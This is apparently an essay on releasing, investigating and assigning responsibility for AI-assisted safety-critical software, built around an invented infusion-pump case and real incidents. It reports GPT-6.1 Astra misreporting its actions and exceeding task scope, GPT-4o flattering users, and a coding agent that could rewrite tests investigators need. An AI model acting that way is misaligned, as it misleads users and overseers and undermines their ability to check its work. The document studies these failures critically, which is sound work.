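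Besides a full release, the options for D1 already included restricting the update to some uses and making approval conditional on a repair by a set date. A manufacturer can also stage a release, starting with a small share of users and expanding if nothing goes wrong. It can combine these forms, and probably should for the pump. A conditional approval needs a consequence for a late repair, because without one it is effectively a full approval.

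Staging works well for finding common faults. If the manufacturer installs the update on 5% of its pumps for a week, those pumps will deliver about 3,850 infusions. A fault that affects one infusion in 1,000 has a 98% chance of appearing at least once in that week. A stage can also reveal problems that no simulator included, such as a hospital network that interrupts the installation.

It is nearly useless for D1. At one freeze in 200,000 infusions, the chance of any freeze that week is about 2%. Serious harm from D1 would occur about once in 80 million infusions, so ruling out a higher rate would take 240 million infusions without such harm, or 60 years of use across the entire fleet. A short stage will also miss faults that build up slowly, such as memory that fills over three months, and harm to patients the first hospitals don't treat. If the manufacturer starts with well-staffed volunteer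 hospitals, it will learn little about short-staffed night shifts.

Staging the pump update also leaves the old alarm fault in pumps that don't have the update yet, so a long stage could do more harm than the known defect, D1. While 5% of pumps have the update, the fault in the other 95% causes about 0.007 expected serious harms in one week and about 0.029 in four weeks. The four-week figure is more than twice the figure for D1 over three months.

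Waymo also owns its cars, and its on-call engineers can take all or part of the fleet off the road at any hour. A pump manufacturer has to write to the hospitals that own the pumps and wait for technicians to reinstall the old version. It should test the reinstallation before the release.

### OpenAI's refusal to release GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a general-purpose AI model due in October. The company had planned to put it into its chatbot, ChatGPT, and its coding tool, Codex. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and on telling users what it had done.

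*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Astra did not accurately disclose its actions in some tests and tended to go beyond its task without checking back. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* adds that the model did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, which OpenAI did not name.

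GPT-6.1 Astra was less "lazy" than earlier models, meaning it was less prone to giving up when a task became difficult. Jain described a trade-off between avoiding laziness and staying within scope, and OpenAI did not let the gain in one make up for the loss in the other. A day before its annual developer conference, when a launch would have been most welcome, OpenAI refused to release the model, so a company can sometimes put a release decision ahead of its schedule.

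The case is limited as evidence about release decisions in general. GPT-6.1 Astra is a general AI model, not a medical or vehicle system, and OpenAI judged it by its own criteria. Without seeing the evaluations and their thresholds, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI set the thresholds beforehand or how far the model was from meeting them. Refusing release was also simpler than it would be for the pump update, because OpenAI's customers could keep using the previous model, which had done better in those two evaluations, while hospitals would be left with a version that has a known alarm fault.

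### The decision record for the pump

Suppose, in the invented case, that both tests of D1 narrowly met their targets. There were five freezes in 1.1 million simulated infusions, and 21 of 22 nurses noticed a frozen display. The release authority is a director with no responsibility for sales or the launch date. A clinical safety officer and a nurse who represents the hospitals must also agree to the release. All the hospitals are in Europe and North America. A real record would name the person in each role.

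| Entry | What the release authority records |
|---|---|
| Decision | Yes, with restrictions, in stages, until 9 February |
| Version | 7.3.0. The configuration manager confirmed that it is identical to the version tested and signed |
| D1, frozen display | Accepted. Waiting three months for the repair would probably cause more harm through the old alarm fault |
| D2, wrong log times after a clock change | Accepted. Installation starts on 9 November, and no clocks change in these hospitals before the approval expires |
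| D3, untraced test | Accepted. An engineer traced the test to a deleted feature and lowered the class from Functional to Life Cycle Data. The test counts as evidence of nothing |
| What AI produced | A coding agent wrote the change, one model wrote 10,000 tests, and another reviewed the code and reported no serious faults. The file holds the models' versions, prompts and settings |
| Who checked it, and how | An engineer and a nurse confirmed the expected answers of 400 safety tests against the requirements. The signer read the 1,500 hazardous lines and examined 30 safety claims. The signer caught 14 of 20 planted faults in earlier trials |
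| Evidence given no weight | The clean AI review, because nobody has qualified the tool, and the 9,600 tests whose answers nobody confirmed |
| Not verified | The simulator's match with real wards, the share of unnoticed freezes that cause serious harm, and the 13,500 lines that the signer did not read |
| Dissent | The hospitals' nurse concurred but objected that wards lend each other pumps, so the restriction on blood-pressure drugs will fail somewhere |
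| Conditions | Hospitals keep the old version on pumps that deliver blood-pressure drugs. 5% of the other pumps get the update for one week before the rest. Every ward gets a warning about D1 and D2 |
| Expiry | 9 February. By then the manufacturer must have released repairs for D1 and D2 |

The nurse's objection is a good one, and the record should keep it even though the director went ahead. The director replied in writing that the comparison with waiting assumed every patient would get the update, so it did not rely on the restriction. At the pessimistic end of both tests, nurses would miss about 7.6 freezes a year, just below the limit of eight. If a ward mixes up its pumps, the update is still probably better for patients overall, but patients on blood-pressure drugs may be worse off. The manufacturer should therefore ask hospitals to report every mix-up, and not wait for an injury.

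The expiry date also needs explaining, because pumps already on wards will keep running after the approval lapses. The date means that nobody may install version 7.3.0 after 9 February, and that the director must decide again, using current figures, what hospitals should do with the pumps that already have it. If the repairs are late, the director cannot simply let the old approval continue. After the clocks go forward in March, D2 could hide the evidence of D1.

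The record also lists the events that would reverse the decision before then:

- Hospitals report six or more freezes in any 30 days. At the expected rate of 20 a year, chance alone would produce this in fewer than 1% of such periods.
- A frozen display contributes to a serious injury.
- A hospital finds an updated pump delivering a blood-pressure drug and cannot prevent a repetition.
- Someone discovers that a key test ran on a different version or had a wrong expected answer.
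- The old alarm fault turns out to be much rarer than the manufacturer believed, which would remove the main reason for shipping early.

For each event, the record names the person who can stop further installations without calling a meeting. Nurses can report only the freezes they notice, so the count used for the six-freeze limit may be too low. The manufacturer should also visit a few wards and compare the displays with what the pumps deliver.

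## When the automated checks pass and harm follows

Suppose, in the same invented case, that version 7.3.0 of the pump software has been in use on the wards for three weeks. A nurse starts a strong painkiller at 10 millilitres an hour, later cuts the rate to 4, and then gives the patient a bolus. After the bolus, the pump returns to 10 instead of 4. Over the next two hours the patient receives 20 millilitres instead of 8 and needs intensive care. None of the three known defects contributed to the error, and every test of the bolus function had passed.

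### The order of work

The manufacturer now has seven jobs:

1. Contain the harm by rolling back, restricting or shutting down the software.
2. Preserve the versions, prompts and logs.
3. Warn users.
4. Find the defect.
5. Find out why each check missed it.
6. Search for the same gap elsewhere.
7. Reopen the release decision.

The first three belong in the first hours, and they can conflict. For example, reinstalling the old version might erase the log that shows what the pump did.

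A rollback can contain the harm, but it may take weeks to reach every pump. A restriction requiring staff to check the rate and re-enter it after a bolus can reach every ward the same day. Shutting the pumps down could leave patients without their drugs. The manufacturer should therefore start with the restriction and then decide whether to roll back as well, taking into account the alarm fault in the old version.

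Suppose one infusion in 2,000 includes a bolus after a change of rate, and 1% of those infusions cause serious harm. The updated pumps deliver about 3.8 million infusions a year, so the new defect would cause about 19 serious harms a year if nobody intervened, compared with 0.4 from the old alarm fault. Even if the restriction prevented 95% of the new harms, the remaining 0.95 a year would be more than twice the harm from the alarm fault. The comparison that justified the release now favours the old version, so the rollback should begin unless a tested repair can reach the wards sooner.

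The pump that harmed the patient should go into a locked cupboard with its software untouched. Technicians should copy the logs of the other pumps before reinstalling anything, unless the delay would keep patients at risk for longer. The manufacturer also needs to save the AI models' versions, prompts and settings, because a provider may retire a model before the investigation ends. It should keep the coding agent's record of its work and the result of every test, including those that never finished. No coding agent should be able to edit the code, the tests or the problem reports until investigators have their copies, because an agent told to fix the bug could rewrite the test that the investigators most need to see.

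A warning can go out before anyone knows the cause. It should explain to nurses what the pump does wrong, how to recognise it and what to do in the meantime. The law may also require a report to the regulator. If one wrong rate in 100 causes serious harm, dozens of other patients have probably received a wrong rate already, and their nurses may have corrected it without reporting it. The warning should include a request for reports of those cases, and investigators can find the rest in the logs.

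In the invented case, engineers reproduce the fault on the preserved version within a day. The coding agent had misread "the previous value" in the specification as the rate the nurse first set. Correcting the code is easy. Explaining the passes takes longer, because five checks missed the fault for different reasons:

| Check | Result | Why it missed the fault |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written test | Passed | It set 10, gave a bolus and expected 10. It never changed the rate first, so both readings of "previous" gave the same answer |
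| Engineer and nurse | Confirmed the expected answer | For that test, 10 was correct |
| Simulated infusions | No wrong dose | The simulator took the "right" dose from the rate the pump itself reported |
| AI review | No serious faults | The code matched the agent's description of it |
| Signer | Approved | The signer read "previous value" the way the agent did |

The manufacturer then has to check whether the same misreading appears elsewhere in the code, such as in the routine that restores the rate after an alarm or a battery change, and whether other tests share the same weakness. All 30,000 simulated infusions used the faulty simulator, so the claim that a wrong dose occurs at most once in 10,000 infusions no longer has any support.

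As the release authority, the director must therefore decide whether to approve the repair and whether to withdraw or renew the approval of version 7.3.0 based on the remaining evidence. The director must also find out which other products were released based on results from the same simulator.

### Four questions about a check that passed

In *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software*, Ferris and Bonilla (2026) give a useful way to examine each case where automated checks miss a problem. They studied a platform that handles scheduling, payroll and note-taking support at a healthcare practice. Its operator had no formal training in software engineering and could not have built it alone. A coding agent wrote the code, separate agents reviewed it, and the operator tried each change in a private copy before approving it for use. The agents had no access to production data.

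The operator could see for herself whether a page or a booking worked. She could not see whether a backup was usable or an audit had finished, so she relied on automated checks, and the clearest failures occurred there. The study's four concerns can be put as questions, each with a failure behind it:

1. *Did the check observe the intended outcome or a stand-in?* Several monitors confirmed that steps in the backup process had happened, without establishing that a usable backup existed.
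2. *Did it run?* An audit stopped running and produced no failure.
3. *Were missing results visible?* One report calculated its pass rate only from the checks that returned a result.
4. *Could it trigger harmful action by itself?* A monitor mistook legitimate long-running work for a failure and repeatedly attempted an automated repair, which disrupted operations. This was the most serious incident.

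The third failure could easily happen with the pump. If 20 of its 400 safety tests crash and the other 380 pass, a report that counts only finished tests gives a pass rate of 100%. But the manufacturer has results for only 95% of the tests, and the missing 20 might include every test of the bolus function.

After confirming a problem, the operator had the agent fix it, look for similar problems elsewhere and record any lesson for later sessions. She also recreated failures to confirm that the checks would catch them. "I don't trust a test just because it passes," she told the researchers. Ferris and Bonilla compared her checks with four outside security references and found that they covered 69 of 84 items (82.1%). That figure shows how many of the concerns have a check, but the backup monitors are a reminder that a check may not work.

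The study covers one operator, one platform and a workflow that kept changing, so it can't show how common these four failures are. The operator had built both the system and its oversight and may have judged them too kindly, although Ferris and Bonilla checked her account against six months of project records where they could. They had no comparison group and do not claim that the workflow reduced defects or made the platform secure. The reviewing agents came from the same model family as the building agent and may have shared its blind spots. The questions are still worth asking elsewhere, because investigators can usually answer them from records.

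### CrowdStrike's update of July 2024

CrowdStrike's Falcon is security software that runs deep inside Windows and starts before most other programs. On 19 July 2024, an update crashed about 8.5 million computers, by Microsoft's estimate, including many in hospitals and airports. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch that had been in the product since February.

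That month, CrowdStrike introduced a new type of detection rule. Its definition listed 21 input fields, but the program that applied the rules received only 20 values. Nothing went wrong for five months because every rule had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the program never needed the missing value. On 19 July, one new rule required a specific value in that field. When the program tried to read the 21st value, it read memory past the end of the list and crashed Windows.

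Several checks had passed. CrowdStrike had 12 automated test cases for the new type, all of which used a wildcard in the 21st field. A stress test also used a rule that matched any value. Before the July rules went out, a tool called the Content Validator compared them with the definition, found the 21 fields the definition listed, and passed the rules.

The validator therefore checked that the rules agreed with a definition, but the outcome that mattered was whether computers could apply them without crashing. Every planned test ran, so no result was missing in the sense of the healthcare study. However, the plan did not include a test with a specific value in the 21st field, and nobody could have seen that omission from a list of 12 passes.

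The most damaging weakness relates to the fourth question. CrowdStrike released changes to Falcon's own code in stages, starting with its internal systems, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. Rule updates went through the validator but had no staged rollout, so when the validator wrongly passed the July rules, they went to customers everywhere. Releasing them to a small group first would almost certainly have stopped them from going further. Computers crashed the next time Windows sent the software a particular kind of notification, so a hundred ordinary computers would probably have shown the fault within minutes.

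CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. This protected computers that had not yet received it but did little for those already crashing repeatedly, many of which technicians had to repair by hand. A manufacturer that plans to rely on rollback should therefore test it on a product that has already failed.

CrowdStrike's later work is a good example of searching for the same gap elsewhere. The company changed its build tool to compare the number of inputs and used it to confirm that no other rule type, on any platform, had the mismatch. It wrote tests with a specific value in each field for all existing rule types. It added a check that stops the program from reading past the end of the list, so a similar mismatch should no longer crash the computer. New rules now go out in stages, and customers can choose when to receive them. This is the company's own account, although it had also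 hired two outside firms to review the code.

The rules at fault were separate from Falcon's AI models, and this kind of validator is an ordinary program. An AI reviewer that checked the rules against the same definition could have made the same mistake.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, is a useful case because the company described how it weighed good test results against people's doubts about the update, though a chatbot is not normally classed as safety-critical and would not fall under the standards for pumps or aircraft. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. It validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions, which OpenAI acknowledged could raise mental health concerns.

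The evaluations before launch generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they did not name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but had no evaluation for it in its release process. It launched the model because of the positive signals from users, and later described this decision as "the wrong call".

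On the first of the four questions, the A/B test measured whether people liked the answers, which is a poor stand-in for whether the answers were good for them, especially with sycophancy, because a flattering answer is likely to please. The training had a similar weakness because OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

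The third question is relevant too, since a missing evaluation leaves no failed result for anyone to notice. The testers' unease was the only sign that an evaluation was missing. Unease like this can justify a delay while someone works out what the testers noticed and writes a test for it, though a release authority could reasonably object that nothing would ever ship if a vague feeling could block every launch. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results look good.

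OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April and by Sunday could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives, which reduced the problem quickly. On Monday it began fully restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Anyone investigating a complaint from that weekend would need to know which prompt was in force as well as which model, so the prompt should be preserved as evidence. Users who noticed a difference had little to compare it with because OpenAI, by its own admission, had not announced the update in advance. It had expected the change to be subtle.

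### Waymo's school-bus recall

In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off with its red lights flashing. In September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for such a bus and then drove around the front of it. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation in October. The school district in Austin, Texas, had meanwhile used cameras on its buses to count about 20 illegal passes by Waymo cars since the start of the school year.

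Waymo updated the software in November and filed a recall in December covering about 3,000 vehicles. The recall consisted of that update, so no vehicle had to visit a workshop. Waymo reported no injuries from the incidents. A test that counts only collisions would therefore have scored each of these passes as a success, although a child could have been crossing. Waymo's release criteria also cover obeying the rules of the road, but the faulty behaviour still reached the public.

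Violations continued after the repair. The district reported five in November, after Waymo had told it of software changes. It asked the company to keep its cars away from schools while children were boarding and leaving buses, but Waymo did not agree. More violations followed the recall. In January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents independently of the regulator, opened its own investigation while NHTSA's was still open.

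The cameras on the buses recorded the outcome itself, and their owner had no stake in Waymo's schedule. The pump manufacturer could get similar evidence by asking a few hospitals to record the rate after every bolus once the repair is in place. Until those records show correct rates, the manufacturer's own tests are the only evidence that the repair works.

### The outages of November 2026

On 13 November 2026, the FAA halted all departures in the United States for more than four hours. According to Chicago Crusader's *Flights resume after four-hour nationwide shutdown* (2026), Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said that the FAA had shut down the air traffic control network after its routers "got overloaded with data" and gave out conflicting information. The FAA said it had tested its systems thoroughly before letting flights resume. Shutting down the network to contain the fault suited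 aircraft still on the ground better than a shutdown would suit infusion pumps in use.

Some people suspected that SMART, an AI-enhanced tool the FAA had recently begun to introduce, caused the ground stop. Its maker, Air Space Intelligence, denied any connection, according to *Old tech blamed for the ground stop that caused flight chaos* (Texas Public Radio, 2026). The company has an obvious interest in denying it, but the FAA also ruled out the tool, according to *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* (Ryan, 2026). Duffy blamed a legacy network and said officials were still working on the details. None of these statements describes a test that passed before the failure, so the ground stop is not yet evidence about testing.

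Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes an outage of its email and office services to a latent Windows defect in the gateway servers that Exchange Online, its email service, uses. The defect came from a fix introduced in July and caused trouble only when three conditions coincided: maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from Teams had moved to the same gateways, and North American use was at its peak. Microsoft considers that combination normal, and it would have done no harm without the defect.

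Microsoft released the fix in stages over several weeks without any sign of trouble, and it then ran worldwide for more than three months, according to a statement by Charles Lamanna, a senior executive, in ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026). Staging would probably have caught CrowdStrike's fault in minutes, but it could not reveal a fault that needed a rare combination of conditions. The load tests missed the defect because they used different traffic conditions and older hardware with fewer processor cores, as El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) reports. The defect was worse on newer machines with more cores.

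An automatic safeguard then spread the failure. When a server stopped responding, the traffic system sent its users to the remaining servers, which overloaded those as well. At worst, more than 80% of the servers in North America were unresponsive. The monitor in the healthcare study acted on a wrong result, but Microsoft's traffic system correctly detected that servers had failed, and its automatic response still made the outage worse. The fourth question should therefore cover correct results too.

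Recovery was slow because the defect was old. Lamanna explained in iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage* that normal rollback and feature flags (switches that turn a function off without a new release) could not quickly reverse a change made months earlier. Engineers had to build an update that restored the earlier code. Waiting traffic at first overloaded the servers that came back, and they failed again. For the pump, this means the old version has to remain available to reinstall for as long as the new one is in use.

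According to internal memos described in IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Issues 'Code Red' After Historic Outlook and Teams Outage*, engineers exchanged more than 11,000 messages in 11 separate chats. One executive wrote that scattered data made it hard to keep a shared record of hypotheses and decisions. A manufacturer should name one person to keep that record from the first hour of an incident. The article also quotes Lamanna as saying that the component had seen "roughly ten years" of acceptable failures. An organisation that accepts each small failure separately may never check whether they share an underlying weakness.

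Early explanations can change. In Business Standard's *Over 80% of servers were down at peak of global outage*, Lamanna first attributed the missing capacity to an unrelated issue from the previous day, but the final report attributes it to planned maintenance. Investigators should date each explanation and keep the old ones.

A Microsoft email outage affected hundreds of British hospitals, surgeries and community services, and some operations were cancelled, according to IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026). Email is not normally safety-critical, but a hospital can make ordinary software part of its care even if the supplier did not design it for that use.

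Microsoft called the cause "a technical issue not related to cyber or AI". Woodruff (2026), in *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It*, accepts this and treats the outages as failures of software that people wrote and reviewed in the old way. He argues that faster, less carefully read AI code will make such failures more common, but concedes that nobody can point to a November outage caused by AI-written code. His concern is reasonable, but these outages are not evidence for it. Microsoft denied only that AI caused the outage and did not say whether a person or a model wrote the July fix, so the case cannot be used to judge human-written code either.

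### What "the tests passed" can mean

After a missed harm, "the tests passed" is a fact that still needs an explanation, and the remedy depends on which explanation is right.

| Explanation | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The check measured a stand-in | Backup monitors that never established whether a backup was usable | Measure the outcome, for instance by restoring a backup |
| The inputs could not expose the fault | CrowdStrike's wildcard in the 21st field | Choose inputs for which right and wrong software give different results |
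| The check did not run, or its missing result disappeared | The healthcare platform's audit and pass rate | Compare the results with the list of planned checks, and never count a missing one as a pass |
| No check existed for this kind of harm | Sycophancy in GPT-4o | Write one, and let a tester's doubt delay the release until it exists |
| The test conditions differed from real use | Microsoft's load tests on older hardware | Test on the equipment and under the combined loads that users have |
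| One result could trigger too much | The CrowdStrike validator, the healthcare monitor | Release in stages, and limit what a check can do without a person's approval |

Several explanations can apply to one incident, as they did at CrowdStrike. A manufacturer under pressure will often promise more tests, but that is the right response to only some of these explanations. If the pump maker asked the same model for another 10,000 tests and ran them in the same simulator, they would probably all pass, and the pump would still return to the wrong rate after a bolus.

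## Holding people responsible for a release

In the invented pump case, a patient is in intensive care because the pump returned to the wrong rate after a bolus. The patient's family, the hospital and the manufacturer all want to know who is responsible. The engineer who signed off the code is the easiest person to name, because their signature is in the release record. But the engineer misread the specification the same way the coding agent did, and several other checks also missed the fault. Whether blaming the engineer is fair depends on what a person must have known and been able to do to be responsible.

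### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the premise that a person is responsible for an action only if they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose among alternatives. Responsibility is easy to assign for ordinary machines. The operator knows from the manual what the machine will do, and so is responsible for using it. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible for the flaw.

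A machine that keeps learning in use disrupts this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The lift's owner gave no wrong command, and the manufacturer could not have predicted what the lift would do after learning from the building's traffic. Matthias concludes that nobody had enough control to be fairly blamed, and he calls this the responsibility gap. He thinks society cannot do without such machines and will have to address the gap in both moral practice and law.

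Critics reply that somebody chose to install the lift, knowing that it would sometimes go wrong. On this view, the people who put a machine into use are responsible for the risk they took, even if they could not foresee the particular error. Matthias concedes part of this in a footnote, saying that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising their dangers.

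The two sides are partly talking about different things. Someone can be blamed for an error only if they could have foreseen and prevented it, but asking them why they ran the risk requires much less. After a failure, people expect an account of what happened, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes, and a complex system makes that account harder to give. A release authority who has accepted a residual risk in writing owes such an account even if no one could have predicted the failure.

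The pump's software does not learn, and engineers reproduced its fault within a day. Matthias thought that people could always find the error in ordinary code and rightly hold the programmer responsible. But he also discussed programs that write other programs, which put a layer of machine-generated code between the programmer and the product. A coding agent does much the same. Engineers can still read that code, so the main obstacle is time. Matthias counts cases where human supervision is impossible "for economic reasons" as part of the problem, which seems too generous to manufacturers. If a manufacturer produces 15,000 lines a week and pays for a close reading of 1,500, somebody made that choice and can be held responsible for it.

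### Blaming the nearest person

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how the nearest human operator tends to absorb the blame after an accident with an automated system. This protects the reputation of the technology and of those who built and managed it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a critical tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Believing there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times ran a front-page headline blaming the accident primarily on human error. The plant's managers had known for weeks about trouble with the pipe that started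 the accident, and had chosen to keep the reactor running.

Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. Ice had blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot had disconnected, and the pilots failed to recover from a stall. Airbus had begun replacing that type of sensor but had not reached this aircraft. Elish points out that an autopilot meets its certification standard as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover goes wrong, the autopilot has still worked as certified, so only the pilot is left to blame.

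Elish acknowledges that the operators' actions made the accident at Three Mile Island worse. She also thinks the pattern has exceptions. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation machine gave several patients massive overdoses, and lawsuits and newspapers blamed the machine and its manufacturer. The public learned of those accidents nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Her comparison suggests that the pump maker should avoid naming a culprit in the first days, when it knows least. The Post Office did the opposite when it held subpostmasters liable for shortfalls that its own software had created.

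### What a signature is good for

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green of the University of Michigan's Ford School examined 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used in government. He argues that people generally cannot do what these policies ask of them, and that the policies create a false sense of security because a faulty system looks acceptable once a human is watching it. When the system fails, the agency that chose it and the company that sold it can blame the frontline worker.

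Green would put the burden on the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review that justification.

There is still a good case for a named sign-off. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* gives two reasons for laws that require one: a person should be present to step in and correct the machine, and a person who is responsible has an incentive to put safeguards in place. Someone who will have to explain a decision has a reason to read the evidence first, whereas members of an unnamed group can each assume that another has read it. When the signer is named, everyone also knows who can refuse the release.

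Holding signers responsible for a release works as an incentive only if more effort would catch more faults. Fear of blame does not give them more time to review, and it may lead to defensive paperwork. Reviewers in experiments have missed many defects even when they were trying to find them. Htin argues that a regulator who requires a task that people cannot reliably perform is in effect requiring a breach of duty.

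Dorner, Thode and colleagues (2026) surveyed 100 developers at five companies for *Quo Vadis, Code Review?*, and 47% expected to be spending more time on code review in five years. Dorner and colleagues conclude that people will remain formally accountable, because tools cannot bear responsibility, but that it may become less clear whose judgement counts when AI writes the code, flags the defects and proposes the repairs. One reason respondents gave for keeping human review was to avoid lawsuits against the company. A review that exists mainly for that purpose is the kind Green warns about.

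Green's study concerns government algorithms, and an engineer approving a pump can usually do more than a frontline official, such as order another test, ask for another week or stop the release. His demand for evidence still applies. Before relying on a signature, a manufacturer should show that the signer can catch the problems it is supposed to cover, for instance by testing the signer with planted faults.

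### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's automated driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian. Uber had designed it not to brake hard once a collision was unavoidable, and relied on the operator in the driver's seat to react.

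The operator was looking down and, according to her phone records, streaming a television show, against company rules. She looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

It also found that Uber's management of the test programme had contributed:

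- Uber's self-driving unit had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division, no dedicated safety manager and no formal safety plan.
- It had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving without fully replacing what that system could do.
- In autumn 2017 it cut the crew from two people to one, which allowed it to run more cars. Other companies, such as Cruise, used two, as Fortune (2019) reported.
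- It had cameras pointing at its operators but seldom checked the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule, retrained nine and dismissed nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had checked this operator's recordings before the crash.

After the crash, Uber put a second person back in the car, began monitoring operators' attention in real time and left the factory braking switched on. None of these changes required a new invention, so the company could have made similar ones before the crash.

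Prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Uber reached a civil settlement with the family, and a county attorney found no basis in 2019 for criminal charges against the company. Htin treats the operator as a "liability sponge" who took the blame for a badly designed system, which is only half right. Her attention may well have drifted because the car usually drove itself, but she knew the rule and chose to start the programme. The stronger complaint is that only she was prosecuted, although managers had known for months that operators used their phones.

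### The TSB fine

In a British case, the person held responsible was more senior. In April 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers' records to a new computer platform, and many of its roughly five million customers could not use their accounts properly. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in December 2022. In April 2023 one of them, the Prudential Regulation Authority, also fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620.

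The regulator faulted Abarca, who had not written any faulty software, for not taking reasonable steps to make sure that TSB supervised its main technology supplier, a company in the same banking group. He had not ensured that TSB kept reassessing whether the supplier could do the work, or obtained enough assurance that it was ready for the move.

The regulator could do this because British banks must assign their important functions to named senior managers and record each manager's responsibilities. A senior manager must take reasonable steps to ensure that their part of the bank meets the rules. To fine a manager, the regulator has to show that they did less than it could reasonably expect of someone in that job, and the project's failure alone does not show this.

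These rules cover finance and do not apply to a company that makes infusion pumps, but the idea of assigning responsibility in advance is still useful. TSB had settled who was responsible for the technology before the migration began, so nobody had to search for a responsible person among those who happened to be closest to the failure.

### Four questions for each person

These arguments and cases suggest a test for anyone involved in a release:

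1. What did they know, or have a duty to find out?
2. What could they change?
3. How much time did they have?
4. Could they stop the release?

Matthias started from knowledge and control. The duty to find out has to be included, because otherwise the safest course for a manager would be never to ask, and Abarca could have pleaded that he did not know the supplier was unready. Time matters because formal control is of little use without it. Green has made this point about human overseers, who "are on a tight schedule" with many cases to review, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025). If someone had too little time, the next step is to find out who set the schedule, because accountability then moves to that person.

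In Tempe, the operator knew her job, could brake, had a clear view for more than five seconds and could have stopped the car, so the answers to all four questions count against her. They also count against the managers, who knew about the phones, could have restored the second operator and had about five months to do it. A finding against the managers does not reduce her responsibility, because accountability is not a fixed amount to be divided between them.

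### Who answers for the pump

Suppose also that, in the pump case, the executive in charge of the product line decided in the spring that installation would take place on 9 November. In September the test team asked for four more weeks to build a check that would measure the simulated dose without relying on the rate the pump reported. The executive refused, and the director who approved the release never heard about the request.

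| Person | Knew or should have found out | Could change | Time | Could stop the release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer who instructed the agent | "The previous value" has two meanings | The code, and the wording, by asking its writer | One week for 15,000 lines | No, but could hold back the change |
| Reviewer who signed off | The same | Could send the code back | 20 hours for 1,500 lines and 30 safety claims | Yes, by refusing |
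| Release authority | Nobody had verified the simulator against real wards | Could demand more tests or set conditions | Could take more | Yes |
| Executive who set the date | The test team wanted a better dose check | The date and the budget | About two months | Yes, by moving the date |
| AI supplier | Its model sometimes misreads unclear instructions | The model and its warnings | Months, but with no knowledge of this pump | No |

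The developer should explain why nobody asked what the phrase meant. Rahman and colleagues call missing reasons, checks and ownership "reviewability debt" because the reviewer has to make up for whatever the author left out. A developer who passes on an agent's code without having understood the requirement creates this debt.

The reviewer had reasonable time and the power to refuse, so the signature was meaningful. But the manufacturer's trials had shown that this reviewer missed 6 of 20 planted faults. The manufacturer relied on the reviewer anyway, and so accepted that some faults would be missed. The reviewer owes an honest account of how the misreading happened, but punishment would probably achieve little beyond making the next reviewer more guarded.

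The director accepted in writing that nobody had checked how closely the simulator matched a ward. One more question, about how the simulator determined the correct dose, would have exposed the weakness. The director is therefore accountable for the decision, even though the executive withheld an important fact.

By this test the executive bears the most responsibility, despite having signed nothing in the file. The executive knew of a specific doubt, had the power and time to resolve it, and kept it from the person who had to accept the risk. A release record should therefore state who set the date and which requests for more time that person turned down. If the test team had never asked for more time, the judgement would change a good deal, and the head of testing would have more to explain.

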